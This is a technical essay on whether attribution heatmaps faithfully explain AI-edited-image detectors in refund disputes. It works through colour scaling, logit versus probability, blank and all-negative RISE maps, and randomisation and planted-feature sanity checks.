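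Training on exchanged images reduces the reliance on the background but does not remove it. An EfficientNet classifier trained only on ordinary edits scored 95.2% on ordinary edits and 56.7% on exchanged images. Trained on an equal mix of the two, it scored 88.8% on ordinary edits and 68.1% on exchanged images. It scored only 57.8% on exchanged images from an editing model absent from the training data.

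The authors limit their conclusions to editing tools that use an autoencoder. Models that work directly on pixels do not leave this trace. Closed commercial editors that redraw the entire picture may well leave one, but they do not provide the intended edit region, so the authors could not run the exact test on them. They call this the main gap in their coverage. Half of the Kuturin edits come from such a service, gpt-image-2, and for these a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the requested region.

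### What a faithful map of a spread cue looks like

Suppose the detector's logits for the egg photograph are −4 for the re-saved original, +4 for the edited file as the tool produced it, and −3 for the version with the original background restored. The edit as a whole raised the logit by 8 units, of which the eggs account for 1 and the rest of the frame for 7. If the contributions simply add up, the share of a faithful map's total that belongs on the eggs is

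(z_restored − z_resaved) / (z_edited − z_resaved) = 1/8 = 12.5%

If we divide the frame into 400 equal patches, 40 of them cover the eggs. Each egg patch contributes 0.025 units on average, and each of the others contributes about 0.019. The faithful map is therefore almost flat, with 12.5% of its total on the eggs, which fill 10% of the area. A map that put most of its total on the eggs would contradict the three scores, even if it looked convincing.

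Even the faithful map can look convincing merely because of how its colours are scaled. If the software stretches the colours from the lowest value to the highest, 0.019 becomes blue and 0.025 becomes red, and the eggs appear as a red shape on a blue background. The moderator would see a strong local highlight, although the difference is only 0.006 units per patch. Printing the highlighted region's share of the total would reveal this.

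In practice the map would also be uneven. Nebioglu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the amount of fine detail in an image and the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The trace is therefore probably stronger on cracked shells or plush fur than on a plain tabletop, whether or not anyone edited those areas. If texture explains the red on the eggs, the untouched cardboard of the tray should be red too.

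Contributions also may not add up. A detector might reach its full score when only half the frame carries the trace. Covering one patch then changes nothing, so an occlusion map is nearly blank even though the cue is strong. But no version of this detector should produce a large contribution from the eggs alone.

A highlight confined to the edited object is therefore suspicious when earlier tests have shown that the cue is spread over the frame. The colour scale is one possible explanation. Another is that the attribution method is tracing the objects in the picture rather than the detector's response, and a third is that the detector has learned the object itself. In the Kuturin data, nine of the ten most common product categories among the generated images are sports nutrition, and these make up about 27% of all the fakes. The researchers warn that a detector could learn to associate protein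 jars with forgery, but they did not test for this. An attribution map for such a detector would mark the jar precisely, and if a customer had edited the jar, the map would look like ideal evidence that the detector had found the edit.

The suspicion does not apply to a detector whose logit barely falls when the background is restored. Such a detector responds to the edited region, so a faithful map should highlight that region. Nebioglu and colleagues print Grad-CAM maps that are consistent with this. The colour spreads over the frame for an ordinary edit and gathers on the edited region once they restore the background. These maps are only illustrations, though, and most detectors in the study miss most exchanged images, so a map can highlight the edited region even when the detector classifies the image as genuine.

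### Useful to the developer, not against the sender

A map that exposes a shortcut can help a developer improve the detector. If maps repeatedly mark protein jars in red, even in genuine photographs, the developer has a specific fault to look for and can collect more genuine photographs of jars. Maps may be most useful for shortcuts of this kind, because the score-shift method of Ricker and colleagues requires versions of an image with and without the suspected cue. They note that it does not work for content, which is hard to change without altering the rest of the photograph.

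A map helps much less with format shortcuts. Compression and autoencoders both affect the entire frame, so a flat map is compatible with either and with several other causes. Kuturin and colleagues found both of their format shortcuts by saving files differently and scoring them again.

An autoencoder's trace is a harder case than a file format because it is real evidence of AI processing. Detecting it largely answers whether a file has been through a generative model, but a refund dispute depends on whether the eggs were broken. The trace would be the same if the customer had used an AI tool to brighten a genuine photograph of broken eggs, and in the factorial test the detector flagged photographs in which nothing had been edited. A map of this cue could support asking the customer for the original file or another photograph. It would not prove that the customer painted in the damage, because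 the detector found only evidence of how the file was processed.

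## What each method draws when the score barely moves

Attribution software will usually return a picture even when the paired check has shown that a detector's logit hardly responds to edits, as with detector A in the table of invented logits. The picture depends on the method, and for most methods a short calculation shows what it will be. The simplest case is a detector that returns the same logit c for every possible image. No real detector is quite like this, but this case shows what each method draws when the image has no effect on the logit.

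### A detector with a constant logit

The correct map for a detector that does not respond to its input is blank, because a feature that the output does not depend on should get a score of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call this axiom Sensitivity(b) in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as the version of the older "dummy" axiom for differentiable models.

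The plain gradient map meets this requirement. If f(x) is the logit for photograph x, the score of pixel value i is

a_i = |∂f/∂x_i|

A gradient map gives a score to each of a colour pixel's three values, and it is common to display the largest of the three, as Wang and colleagues describe. If the detector's output is constant, its derivatives are all zero, so the map is blank. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the photograph, also gives a blank map.

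Occlusion also gives a score of zero for every patch k:

a_k = f(x) − f(x with patch k blurred) = c − c = 0

The formula for integrated gradients, with a baseline image x′, is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Every slope is zero, so every score is too. The method also satisfies an axiom called completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the difference in output between the photograph and the baseline:

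Σ IG_i = f(x) − f(x′)

For a constant detector, completeness requires the attributions to sum to c − c = 0. That alone would still allow scores of +5 and −5, so the dummy axiom is also needed. But completeness gives the scores a unit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that the axiom "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". A pixel with a score of 0.5 accounts for half a logit unit of the difference from the baseline.

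Grad-CAM is less reliable. Its map is

ReLU(Σ_k w_k A_k)

where A_k is the grid from filter k, w_k is the average slope of the logit over the cells of that grid, and ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the logit is constant because the classifier ignores the grids, every w_k is zero and the map is blank. A logit can be constant for other reasons, though. Imagine a network with a single final grid, scaled so that its cells always add up to 1, whose logit is the sum of those cells. The logit is 1 for every image, but its slope with respect to each cell is also 1. Grad-CAM then returns the grid itself, including whatever pattern the filter found in the photograph. The dummy axiom therefore does not hold for Grad-CAM in general.

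RISE fails the axiom in a different way. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, estimate the score of pixel λ from N random masks as

S(λ) = (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σ_i f(x ⊙ M_i) · M_i(λ)

Here x ⊙ M_i is the photograph darkened by mask i, M_i(λ) is 1 where the mask leaves the pixel visible and 0 where it blacks the pixel out, and E[M] is the average mask value. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) interprets S(λ) more simply as the mean score of the masked images in which pixel λ is visible, ignoring the masks' soft edges. For a constant detector, this mean is c at every pixel. If c is −8, the map is −8 everywhere and has no positive part.

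In the original method, Petsiuk and colleagues weighted the masks by probabilities, which are never below zero, so the map could not be all negative. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) also uses probabilities. The negative maps appear when someone uses raw logits in the same formula, as Kuturin and colleagues did.

Attention rollout does not change at all. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced the method. If A_l is the attention table for layer l, averaged over its parallel attention heads, and I is the identity matrix, which stands for the information that bypasses the layer, then

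R = Ã_L · … · Ã_2 · Ã_1, with Ã_l = ½(A_l + I)

*AtMan* (2023) notes that rollout "disregards the output distribution", so a constant detector gets the same detailed map as any other detector with the same encoder. The first-fix and selected detectors of Kuturin and colleagues share an encoder, so rollout draws the same map for both on any given photograph. The map describes even the encoder only approximately. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of how attention passes information along, not of how the network's internal values evolve.

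### From constant to nearly constant

A real detector's logit always varies a little. Suppose it stays between −8.01 and −7.99 for every image, including blurred and masked ones. Of the methods that return zero for a constant detector, only occlusion is certain to return tiny values here. Each of its scores is the difference between two outputs, so none can exceed 0.02.

A slope has no such limit, because a function can rise and fall steeply within a narrow range. The logit

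f(x) = −8 + 0.01 · sin(1000x)

never leaves the range, but its slope at x = 0 is 10. Integrated gradients can fail in the same way when there is more than one pixel. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = −8 + 0.01 · sin(1000(x₁ − x₂))

with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The two pixels are equal all along the path, so the slopes stay at +10 and −10, and these are also the two scores. They add up to zero, as completeness requires, but each is 500 times the whole range of the detector's output. The example is contrived. It shows, however, that large scores from a gradient method do not prove that the detector responds to any change as large as an edit, and gradients of ordinary image classifiers are known to be noisy.

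With RISE the main problem is sampling noise. Petsiuk and colleagues drew their masks on a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with each cell equally likely to be visible or dark, and used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. By chance, some cells are visible slightly more often than others. If we ignore the blending between neighbouring cells, the standard deviation of a cell's score for a constant logit c is

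|c| / √N

For c = −8 and 4,000 masks, the noise is about 0.13, more than six times the 0.02 range of the detector's output, so the pattern in the map comes almost entirely from the masks. Reducing the noise to 0.002 would take 16 million masks. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and show maps with background noise, which remains partly because they sampled only some of the possible masks.

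The noise grows with |c| because RISE multiplies every mask by the full score, even when the score never changes. Subtracting the average score of the masked images from each weight gives a constant detector a map of exactly zero. For other detectors, the noise then depends on how much the score varies, not how far it is from zero. Running RISE twice with different random masks is an easy check, since a red area that moves between runs is probably noise. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found that LIME, which also uses random masks, can give a different map for the same prediction when only the random seed changes.

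Grad-CAM maps of a nearly constant detector can look much more convincing than RISE noise. The grids A_k record where the network detected patterns, whether or not the classifier uses them. If the weights w_k are tiny but not zero, the map is a faint combination of these grids. In a photograph of a plush toy, some grids probably follow the toy's outline, so the faint map may too. Changing the colour scale is enough to turn it into a strong red highlight.

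### How the colour scale hides the size of an effect

Suppose we divide a photograph into four patches and compute occlusion maps for two imaginary detectors, E and F. Both detectors' logits vary by about 3 units between photographs, so a drop of a given size means roughly the same for each.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector E, drop in logit | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
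| Detector F, drop in logit | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| E, divided by its maximum | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| F, divided by its maximum | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The effects differ by a factor of 500, but after the division the two maps are identical, with patch 3 fully red in both.

Scaling each map by its own values is reasonable for a figure in a paper, where the aim is usually to compare patterns. Kuturin and colleagues do this in their gallery of example maps and warn in the caption that a panel shows where the relevance concentrates, not how much there is. This warning is easily lost when someone moves the image into another program.

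Hiding the weakest parts of a map does not help if the cutoff is relative. Kuturin and colleagues would show a map beside the verdict, with a filter that removes everything below the 80th percentile of the map's own values. If the values are all different, about a fifth of them survive, however small they are. The highlighted area then looks more definite because the filter has removed the faint surroundings that might have made a viewer doubtful.

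Common display rules treat all-negative maps in contradictory ways. If RISE scores three regions −8.2, −8.0 and −7.9, the region with −7.9 ranks highest as evidence of forgery.

| Display rule | Region at −8.2 | Region at −8.0 | Region at −7.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set negative values to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stretch from lowest to highest | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Divide by the maximum | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1 |

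The first rule produces a blank map. Stretching produces a full range of colours from a difference of 0.3. Dividing by the maximum reverses the order because the maximum is negative, so the region with the least evidence of forgery gets the highest value. Taking absolute values also reverses the order. Anyone who receives only the finished picture can't tell which rule the software applied.

### A probability that stays flat while the logit moves

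An unresponsive logit is easy to confuse with a saturated probability, since in both cases the displayed score stays put. The slope of the sigmoid shows the difference. For a logit z and a probability p,

dp/dz = p(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 the slope is 0.25. At p = 0.0004, the median probability that the first-fix detector gave to generated images in their native format, it is about 0.0004. The same small change in the logit therefore moves the probability about 625 times less. (This ignores calibration, which rescales the logit first.)

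Suppose a detector gives a photograph a probability of 0.0004, and blurring the broken eggs lowers the logit by 2. A second detector gives the same photograph a probability of 0.5, and the same blur lowers its logit by only 0.0014. Both probabilities fall by about 0.00035, so occlusion maps computed from the probability would give the eggs about the same score, even though the first detector clearly responds to them and the second practically does not.

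The choice between logit and probability affects some methods' maps more than others. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p), which is the same for every pixel. The two gradient maps therefore look identical once the software scales each by its maximum, and the same is true of Grad-CAM. Occlusion maps can differ because occlusion makes large changes, and the sigmoid compresses some of these more than others. The following table shows the effect of blurring three patches, one at a time, in a photograph with a logit of 10.

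| Patch | Logit after blurring | Drop in logit | Share of largest drop | Drop in probability | Share of largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 25% | 0.0003 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 50% | 0.0024 | 2% |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 100% | 0.1192 | 100% |

The logit map shows all three patches, but the probability map shows only patch 3, even though patch 2 has half as much effect on the logit. A reviewer using the probability map would conclude that the evidence was confined to one place.

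Rounding can make a gradient map blank even when the detector responds to its input. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most software uses, a logit above about 17 gives a probability of exactly 1. The sigmoid's slope, computed as p(1 − p), is then zero, and so is every gradient that passes through it.

Kuturin and colleagues attribute the failure of every map on the first-fix detector to measuring a "saturated output". A saturated probability can't be the cause, because the maps explain the raw logit. Their explanation therefore holds only if the logit itself is nearly constant, and they report no direct measurement of that.

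### Flat near the photograph, but not everywhere

A logit can also be flat near one photograph and vary a great deal elsewhere. Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients for functions of this kind. Their example has a single variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At the input x = 2 the slope is zero, so the plain gradient gives x no credit, even though changing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. This violates a second axiom, Sensitivity(a), which says that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score.

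Integrated gradients deals with the plateau by including slopes from the whole path. Between the baseline of 0 and the input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second half, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives

IG = 2 × ½ = 1

which is exactly f(2) − f(0).

A detector may behave similarly if it needs only a few traces of editing to reach its highest score. In a heavily edited photograph, a tiny change to one pixel then has no effect, so the gradient map is blank even though removing all the traces would lower the logit by several units. Integrated gradients will recover the difference in logits between the photograph and the baseline if that difference is large. If the detector is flat everywhere, integrated gradients also produces a blank map, because the gradient is zero along every path.

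The result also depends on the baseline. If we start from x = 1.5 in the example, the whole path lies on the plateau and the attribution is zero again. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. It is less obvious what kind of photograph would contain no signal for a forgery detector. Kuturin and colleagues use a blurred copy of the photograph. Blurring removes much of the fine detail where traces of generation are likely to be, but a detector could give the blurred copy almost any logit. Even a logit of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5, not to an absence of evidence. It is safest to read such a map as dividing up the difference between the photograph's logit and the baseline's, both of which the software can print.

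Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend checking that the scores add up to this difference. They found that 20 to 300 steps along the path were usually enough to get within 5%. If the photograph has a logit of −8.00 and the blurred copy −8.01, the scores should add up to 0.01. A sum of 0.4 would mean the numerical error is much larger than the difference itself, and the calculation needs more steps.

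### Blank and all-negative maps in practice

The RISE maps in the Kuturin study show what happens with a detector that gives most edited photographs negative logits. The researchers counted how many maps had a positive score anywhere:

| | First-fix detector | Selected detector |
|---|---|---|
| Edited photographs | 100 | 200 |
| Photographs on which the detector fires | 4 | 75 |
| RISE maps with a positive score anywhere | 4 | 5 |

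The 96 photographs without a positive score are the same 96 that the first-fix detector missed, as one would expect if the logit stays negative whatever the masks cover.

The selected detector does not fit this explanation. It fired on 75 photographs, so at least 70 of those it correctly flagged have no positive score in their RISE maps. Kuturin and colleagues conclude that misses account for only part of the problem. Another part may come from how RISE computes its scores. Each score is the average logit of masked copies of the photograph, and if the masks follow the usual settings, about half of each copy is black. A detector may well flag the complete photograph but give most of these copies a negative logit. The sign of the map would then reflect the detector's response to the masked copies, not to the complete photograph. Printing the copies' average logit beside the original's logit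 would show whether this happened.

An all-negative map can still contain information in the order of its scores. Kuturin and colleagues' deletion test uses only that order, and RISE had the largest advantage over random maps when they ran it on edited photographs. Setting negative values to zero before display would have erased 195 of these 200 RISE maps. Any measure that requires positive scores can use only the remaining five, so they do not rank RISE by its localisation scores.

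Chefer relevance gave an all-zero map for all 100 edited photographs in the benchmark of the first-fix detector, for a reason unrelated to the detector's response. The method multiplies each attention weight by the slope of the logit with respect to that weight, discards negative products and combines the layers much as rollout does. The researchers traced the blank maps to the software. The encoder calculates the attention weights it returns separately from its output, so the logit does not depend on them and there is no slope to use. They found the same fault in all 24 layers. In an earlier run on a related detector, the method had produced usable maps.

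Kuturin and colleagues did not try to fix the fault, which would have required capturing the attention weights that the network actually uses. They recorded the maps as invalid and reported no score for the method. If they had counted the maps as ordinary results, readers might have taken the blank maps as evidence about the detector or the method's quality.

Grad-CAM, adapted to the transformer, returned blank maps for only 7 of the 200 edited photographs and 9 of the 60 wholly generated images, all scored by the selected detector. The ReLU in its formula is a likely cause, because it turns a map with only negative values into zeros. The detector may still respond strongly to an image whose map is blank for this reason, with every region appearing to push the logit towards "genuine".

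A blank map is therefore weak evidence that a detector is unresponsive. The cause could also be a discarded negative map, a local plateau, rounding or a programming fault. To tell these apart, one can run the same method on an image the detector is known to respond to, such as a generated photograph whose logit falls by several units when the photograph is blurred. If that map is blank too, the method or its software is probably at fault.

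### What to settle before computing the map

Explaining the logit avoids the distortions of the sigmoid and makes the map directly comparable with the response from the paired check, which is also in logit units. The one complication is that RISE scores become hard to interpret when the logits are far from zero. Subtracting the average score of the masked copies corrects this, but the sign then means "above or below average" instead of "for or against forgery".

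The software should also keep the original numbers and colour every map from one detector and method on the same fixed scale. The top of that scale could be the typical largest drop among forgeries to which the detector is known to respond. If that drop is 2 logit units, a photograph whose largest drop is 0.004 will appear almost uncoloured, as it should. The scale cannot carry over to another detector without a fresh measurement, because the size of a logit unit is arbitrary. It can't carry over to another method either, as the scores have different units:

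| Method | Unit of a score | What to store with the map |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | logit change per unit of pixel value | largest slope |
| Integrated gradients | logit units | logits of photograph and baseline, sum of scores |
| Occlusion | logit units | largest drop, patch size |
| RISE | logit units | average and spread of the masked copies' logits, number of masks |
| Grad-CAM | depends on the network's internal values | layer, largest value before scaling |
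| Attention rollout | share of attention | nothing in logit units exists |

A record of an attribution map should include the settings because they affect the result. Bansal and colleagues show an example in which the area of positive evidence on an occlusion map grows with the patch size, although the photograph and classifier stay the same. So a score drop of 0.5 for a small patch is not comparable with the same drop for a patch ten times as large.

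Blank maps should stay blank, because stretching the colours of an almost empty map or substituting a map from another method would create a highlight where the chosen method produced none. Kuturin and colleagues regard an empty map as "an honest answer" for a genuine photograph. Logging blank maps, all-negative maps and failed runs separately also prevents misleading averages. When Kuturin and colleagues first ran SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on the selected detector, the graphics card ran out of memory on most images, leaving results for only 45 of the 200 edited photographs and 10 of the 60 generated ones. They discarded these results and ran both methods again on the full sets.

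## Testing whether the method depends on the trained model

An untrained network still returns a logit for the egg photograph, and an attribution method will still draw a heatmap for it. If that heatmap looks much like the trained detector's, what the detector learned about forgery has little influence on the heatmap. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this comparison into two tests that researchers still apply to new methods.

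### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test destroys the model step by step:

1. Compute the map for a photograph with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each of these maps with the original one.

A variant of this test randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others trained, which shows how much the map depends on each layer. For the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights always changes the map.

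The second test destroys the relation between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the same kind of network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels, which it could do only by memorising them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Suppose someone trained a network on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its maps matched those of a network trained on the correct diagnoses, the maps could not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

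The researchers measured similarity in several ways to avoid relying on visual impressions. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch in brightness, contrast and pattern. A third measure compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

The first test mainly used Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and randomised it in 17 stages. The second used small networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that sets negative slopes to zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU, produced nearly the same map however much of the network was random. So did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies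 that map by a Grad-CAM map. With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores changed almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird in the photograph stayed visible for many stages.

### How a random network draws outlines

Adebayo and colleagues printed their maps beside the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The two looked strikingly similar, especially for guided backpropagation and its variants. Viewers can mistake edges for an explanation because edges outline the objects where they expect to find the evidence. On the egg photograph, an edge detector would trace the cracks in the shells.

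A small calculation in the paper shows why a network can produce such outlines without any training. Take a network with a single random filter of 3 by 3 weights. The filter slides over a grey photograph, a ReLU sets its negative outputs to zero, and the network adds up the rest to give a score L. The slope for the pixel at position (i, j) is

∂L/∂x_ij = Σ_k Σ_m a_(i+k, j+m) · w_km

where k and m run from −1 to 1, w_km are the filter's weights, and a is 1 where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. On a plain tabletop the filter is active everywhere or nowhere, so all the pixels get the same slope. Along a crack it is active at some positions and not at others. The slopes there differ from their surroundings, and the crack appears in the map.

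Integrated gradients maps can also resemble the photograph for another reason. The method multiplies the slopes by the difference between the photograph and the baseline, and that difference doesn't depend on the detector. The next table uses invented numbers for four patches.

| Patch | Difference from baseline | Slope, trained | Score, trained | Slope, random | Score, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
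| 1 | 0.9 | +2 | +1.8 | −3 | −2.7 |
| 2 | 0.6 | +2 | +1.2 | +2 | +1.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 | +3 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0 | +4 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

If we ignore the signs of the scores, the patches rank in the same order for both networks, giving a rank correlation of 1. With the signs included, the correlation is −0.4. A heatmap that shows only the size of each score would therefore look much the same for both networks.

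Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. They randomised Inception layer by layer and computed integrated gradients with and without the multiplication. Without it, the maps looked random from the third stage on, and their SSIM with the original map was about half that of the maps computed with the multiplication. By contrast, on BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive from negative film reviews, the maps changed under randomisation whether or not they multiplied. This is probably because a word's score is a sum over many internal dimensions in which positive and negative values cancel. They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier.

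That comparison matters even more for forgery detectors when the baseline is a blurred copy of the photograph, as in the Kuturin study. Subtracting the blurred copy leaves edges and fine texture, and is a standard way to make an edge map. The multiplier therefore highlights cracked shells and plush fur regardless of the detector's slopes.

### The similarity measure can decide the result

*qZACH-ViT* (2026) studies a small transformer for medical images. After the model was fully randomised, one kind of map was almost unchanged by cosine similarity, at 0.963, where 1 means identical up to scale. However, its ranking of patches had changed completely. The rank correlation with the original map was negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. RISE and a gradient-weighted version of attention rollout also kept a cosine similarity close to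 1 while their rankings deteriorated.

For RISE the arithmetic is simple. Its map of a detector with a constant logit is that constant plus sampling noise from the masks. For two such maps made from N masks each, with independent noise and logits of the same sign, the cosine is about

1 / (1 + 1/N)

With 4,000 masks this is 0.9997, although the patterns in the two maps are unrelated. Rank correlation is unaffected by the shared constant and would be close to zero.

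SSIM has the opposite weakness, according to Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. For a patch of maps A and B, the index is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores in the patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the second factor nearly vanishes. For uniform noise between 0 and 1, with the usual C₂ of 0.0009, it is about 0.005. The test counts a low value as a good result, so a method that ignores the detector and draws fresh noise each time would get an almost perfect score. Binder and colleagues prove that, for given patch means and as long as the covariance is not negative, no map can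 be expected to do better than an uncorrelated one.

This is probably part of why gradient maps did well in the original tests, since gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise. Binder and colleagues instead measured how well each map agreed with the effects of covering parts of the image. On this measure, guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation test, clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients.

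Recent papers have changed the measurement in response. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, and reports rank correlation and the similarity of edge directions. Its rank correlation ignores signs, though, so a multiplier like the one in integrated gradients can still inflate it. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather forecasts, compares the trained model's map with those of five randomised models and also compares each map with the input. This helps because a map that correlates strongly with its input is likely to change little under randomisation for that reason alone.

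Using several measures, keeping the signs and drawing several random networks deals with most of these problems. A separate check can easily detect a method that produces noise. It consists of computing the map twice on the same trained detector, with different random seeds if the method uses any, and once more on a copy of the photograph with a harmless change. If these maps disagree with each other, a difference between the maps from the trained and random networks is not evidence that the method depends on the trained model.

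### What a random top layer leaves intact

Binder and colleagues also object that randomising only the upper layers must leave parts of a faithful map almost unchanged. The network is then g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g is the random upper part. If φ does not respond to a pixel, g cannot respond to it either. A faithful map therefore gives that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation, so both maps are blank there. They could differ there only if the method were less faithful, for instance noisier.

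Binder and colleagues illustrated this with VGG-16, an object classifier. They randomised everything above its twelfth layer, using five different seeds, and made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. In every version, the maps still showed grass and the surface of a lake as irrelevant, and the outline of a fish and the features of a face remained visible.

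Randomising a layer changes a network even less if the network has skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When the researchers randomised individual layers of ResNet-34, which has such connections, the logits for all 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones. The model had hardly changed, so an unchanged attribution map was correct.

Even if both objections hold, a map should change when the network's behaviour has changed completely. Binder and colleagues accept that a good method should be sensitive to the model's parameters, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. It is therefore sensible to check first how much randomisation has impaired the detector. If it still separates genuine photographs from fakes, the randomisation has not gone far enough to test the method. Full randomisation gives a clearer result. In *GeoXplain*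 (2026), a study of the weather model Aurora, integrated gradients and RISE gave almost constant maps over three cases and five seeds after all the model's weights were randomised.

In a forgery detector with a ready-made encoder, φ is the encoder and g is the head, the only part trained on forgeries. Randomising the whole network is therefore too easy a test, since a map can change merely because the encoder no longer recognises fur or eggshell. The informative test keeps the encoder and replaces the head, though even a faithful map will then retain some of its structure. Attention rollout necessarily fails this test because its map doesn't depend on the head.

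### The choice of task and model

On a photograph with one object in the middle, a trained network and a random one may both highlight the object, and for the trained network this may even be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the original tests relied too much on such photographs. The task determines both which images the researchers use and what the trained model learns, so it confounds the comparison. They propose to average over tasks:

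Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S(x; M_t) is the map of image x for a model trained on task t, M′ is a random model, and the last factor is the probability of the task given the image. A method is insensitive to the model only if Λ is close to zero.

They then designed tasks for which the right map was known. In one, the model had to classify images of handwritten digits as complete or incomplete, and half of the images lacked the digit's lower half. In another, each picture contained two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The model for this second task was right about 77% of the time. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the espresso for the trained model but both objects for a random one. The revised test therefore gives no reason to reject either method.

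The paper shows convincingly that guided backpropagation can depend on the model. It gives weaker evidence that the method's maps can be trusted, since a visible difference on a single task is enough to pass, and most of the evidence consists of example pictures. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the condition is too weak to distinguish between methods. The original failure still matters for refund disputes, where the damaged item usually fills the centre of the frame. A fairer test would use a photograph of two equally detailed objects, with an edit in only one and the original pixels restored everywhere else. It would also use a detector whose logit is known to rise with that edit.

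The network's architecture also affects the results. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) extended both tests to networks that locate and name objects in a picture, a task unrelated to forgery detection. They applied guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and smoothed versions of both to three networks, and scored the effect of full randomisation by inspecting 15 images. A higher score means the maps were more sensitive to the weights.

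| Network | Guided backpropagation, plain and smoothed | Integrated gradients, plain and smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the network than on the method, but their evidence is weak. Guided backpropagation only modifies ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so on that network the method is identical to the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, a checkerboard pattern in the maps remained after randomisation and kept the SSIM high. The paper also contradicts itself. One passage says that all the methods pass the weight test, while the conclusion says that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests, even though the label test covered only a version of SSD.

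In the label test, the printed examples for smoothed integrated gradients come in pairs, one map from a network trained on correct labels and one from a network trained on random labels. The largest scores in each pair differ by a factor of more than ten trillion. Padmanabhan and colleagues scaled each map to its own range, so the visible difference was mostly in texture. The raw maps are therefore worth comparing as well.

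Both papers imply that a developer cannot assume a method will pass the test because it passed in a published study. The developer has to repeat the test with the actual detector, on the kind of photograph that people will dispute.

### Planting a feature that the model has to use

Randomisation can show that a map changes with the model, but not that the map is right about either version. For that, someone has to know what the model uses. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, arranged this by planting the answer in the training data:

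1. Collect photographs of two bird species that are easy to confuse.
2. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With r = 0.5 the birds no longer give any information about the label.
3. Add an artefact, such as a watermark, to a known region of every image whose new label is positive.
4. Train a network on the result and measure its accuracy on new images prepared in the same way.
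5. Compute the share of the map that falls within the region of the artefact.

Without the artefact, no model can expect an accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r. If r = 0.5, the probability of getting at least 190 of 200 test images right by guessing is about 10⁻⁴⁴, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using the artefact. The share in the last step is

Attr% = Σ_(i in region) |s_i| / Σ_(all i) |s_i|

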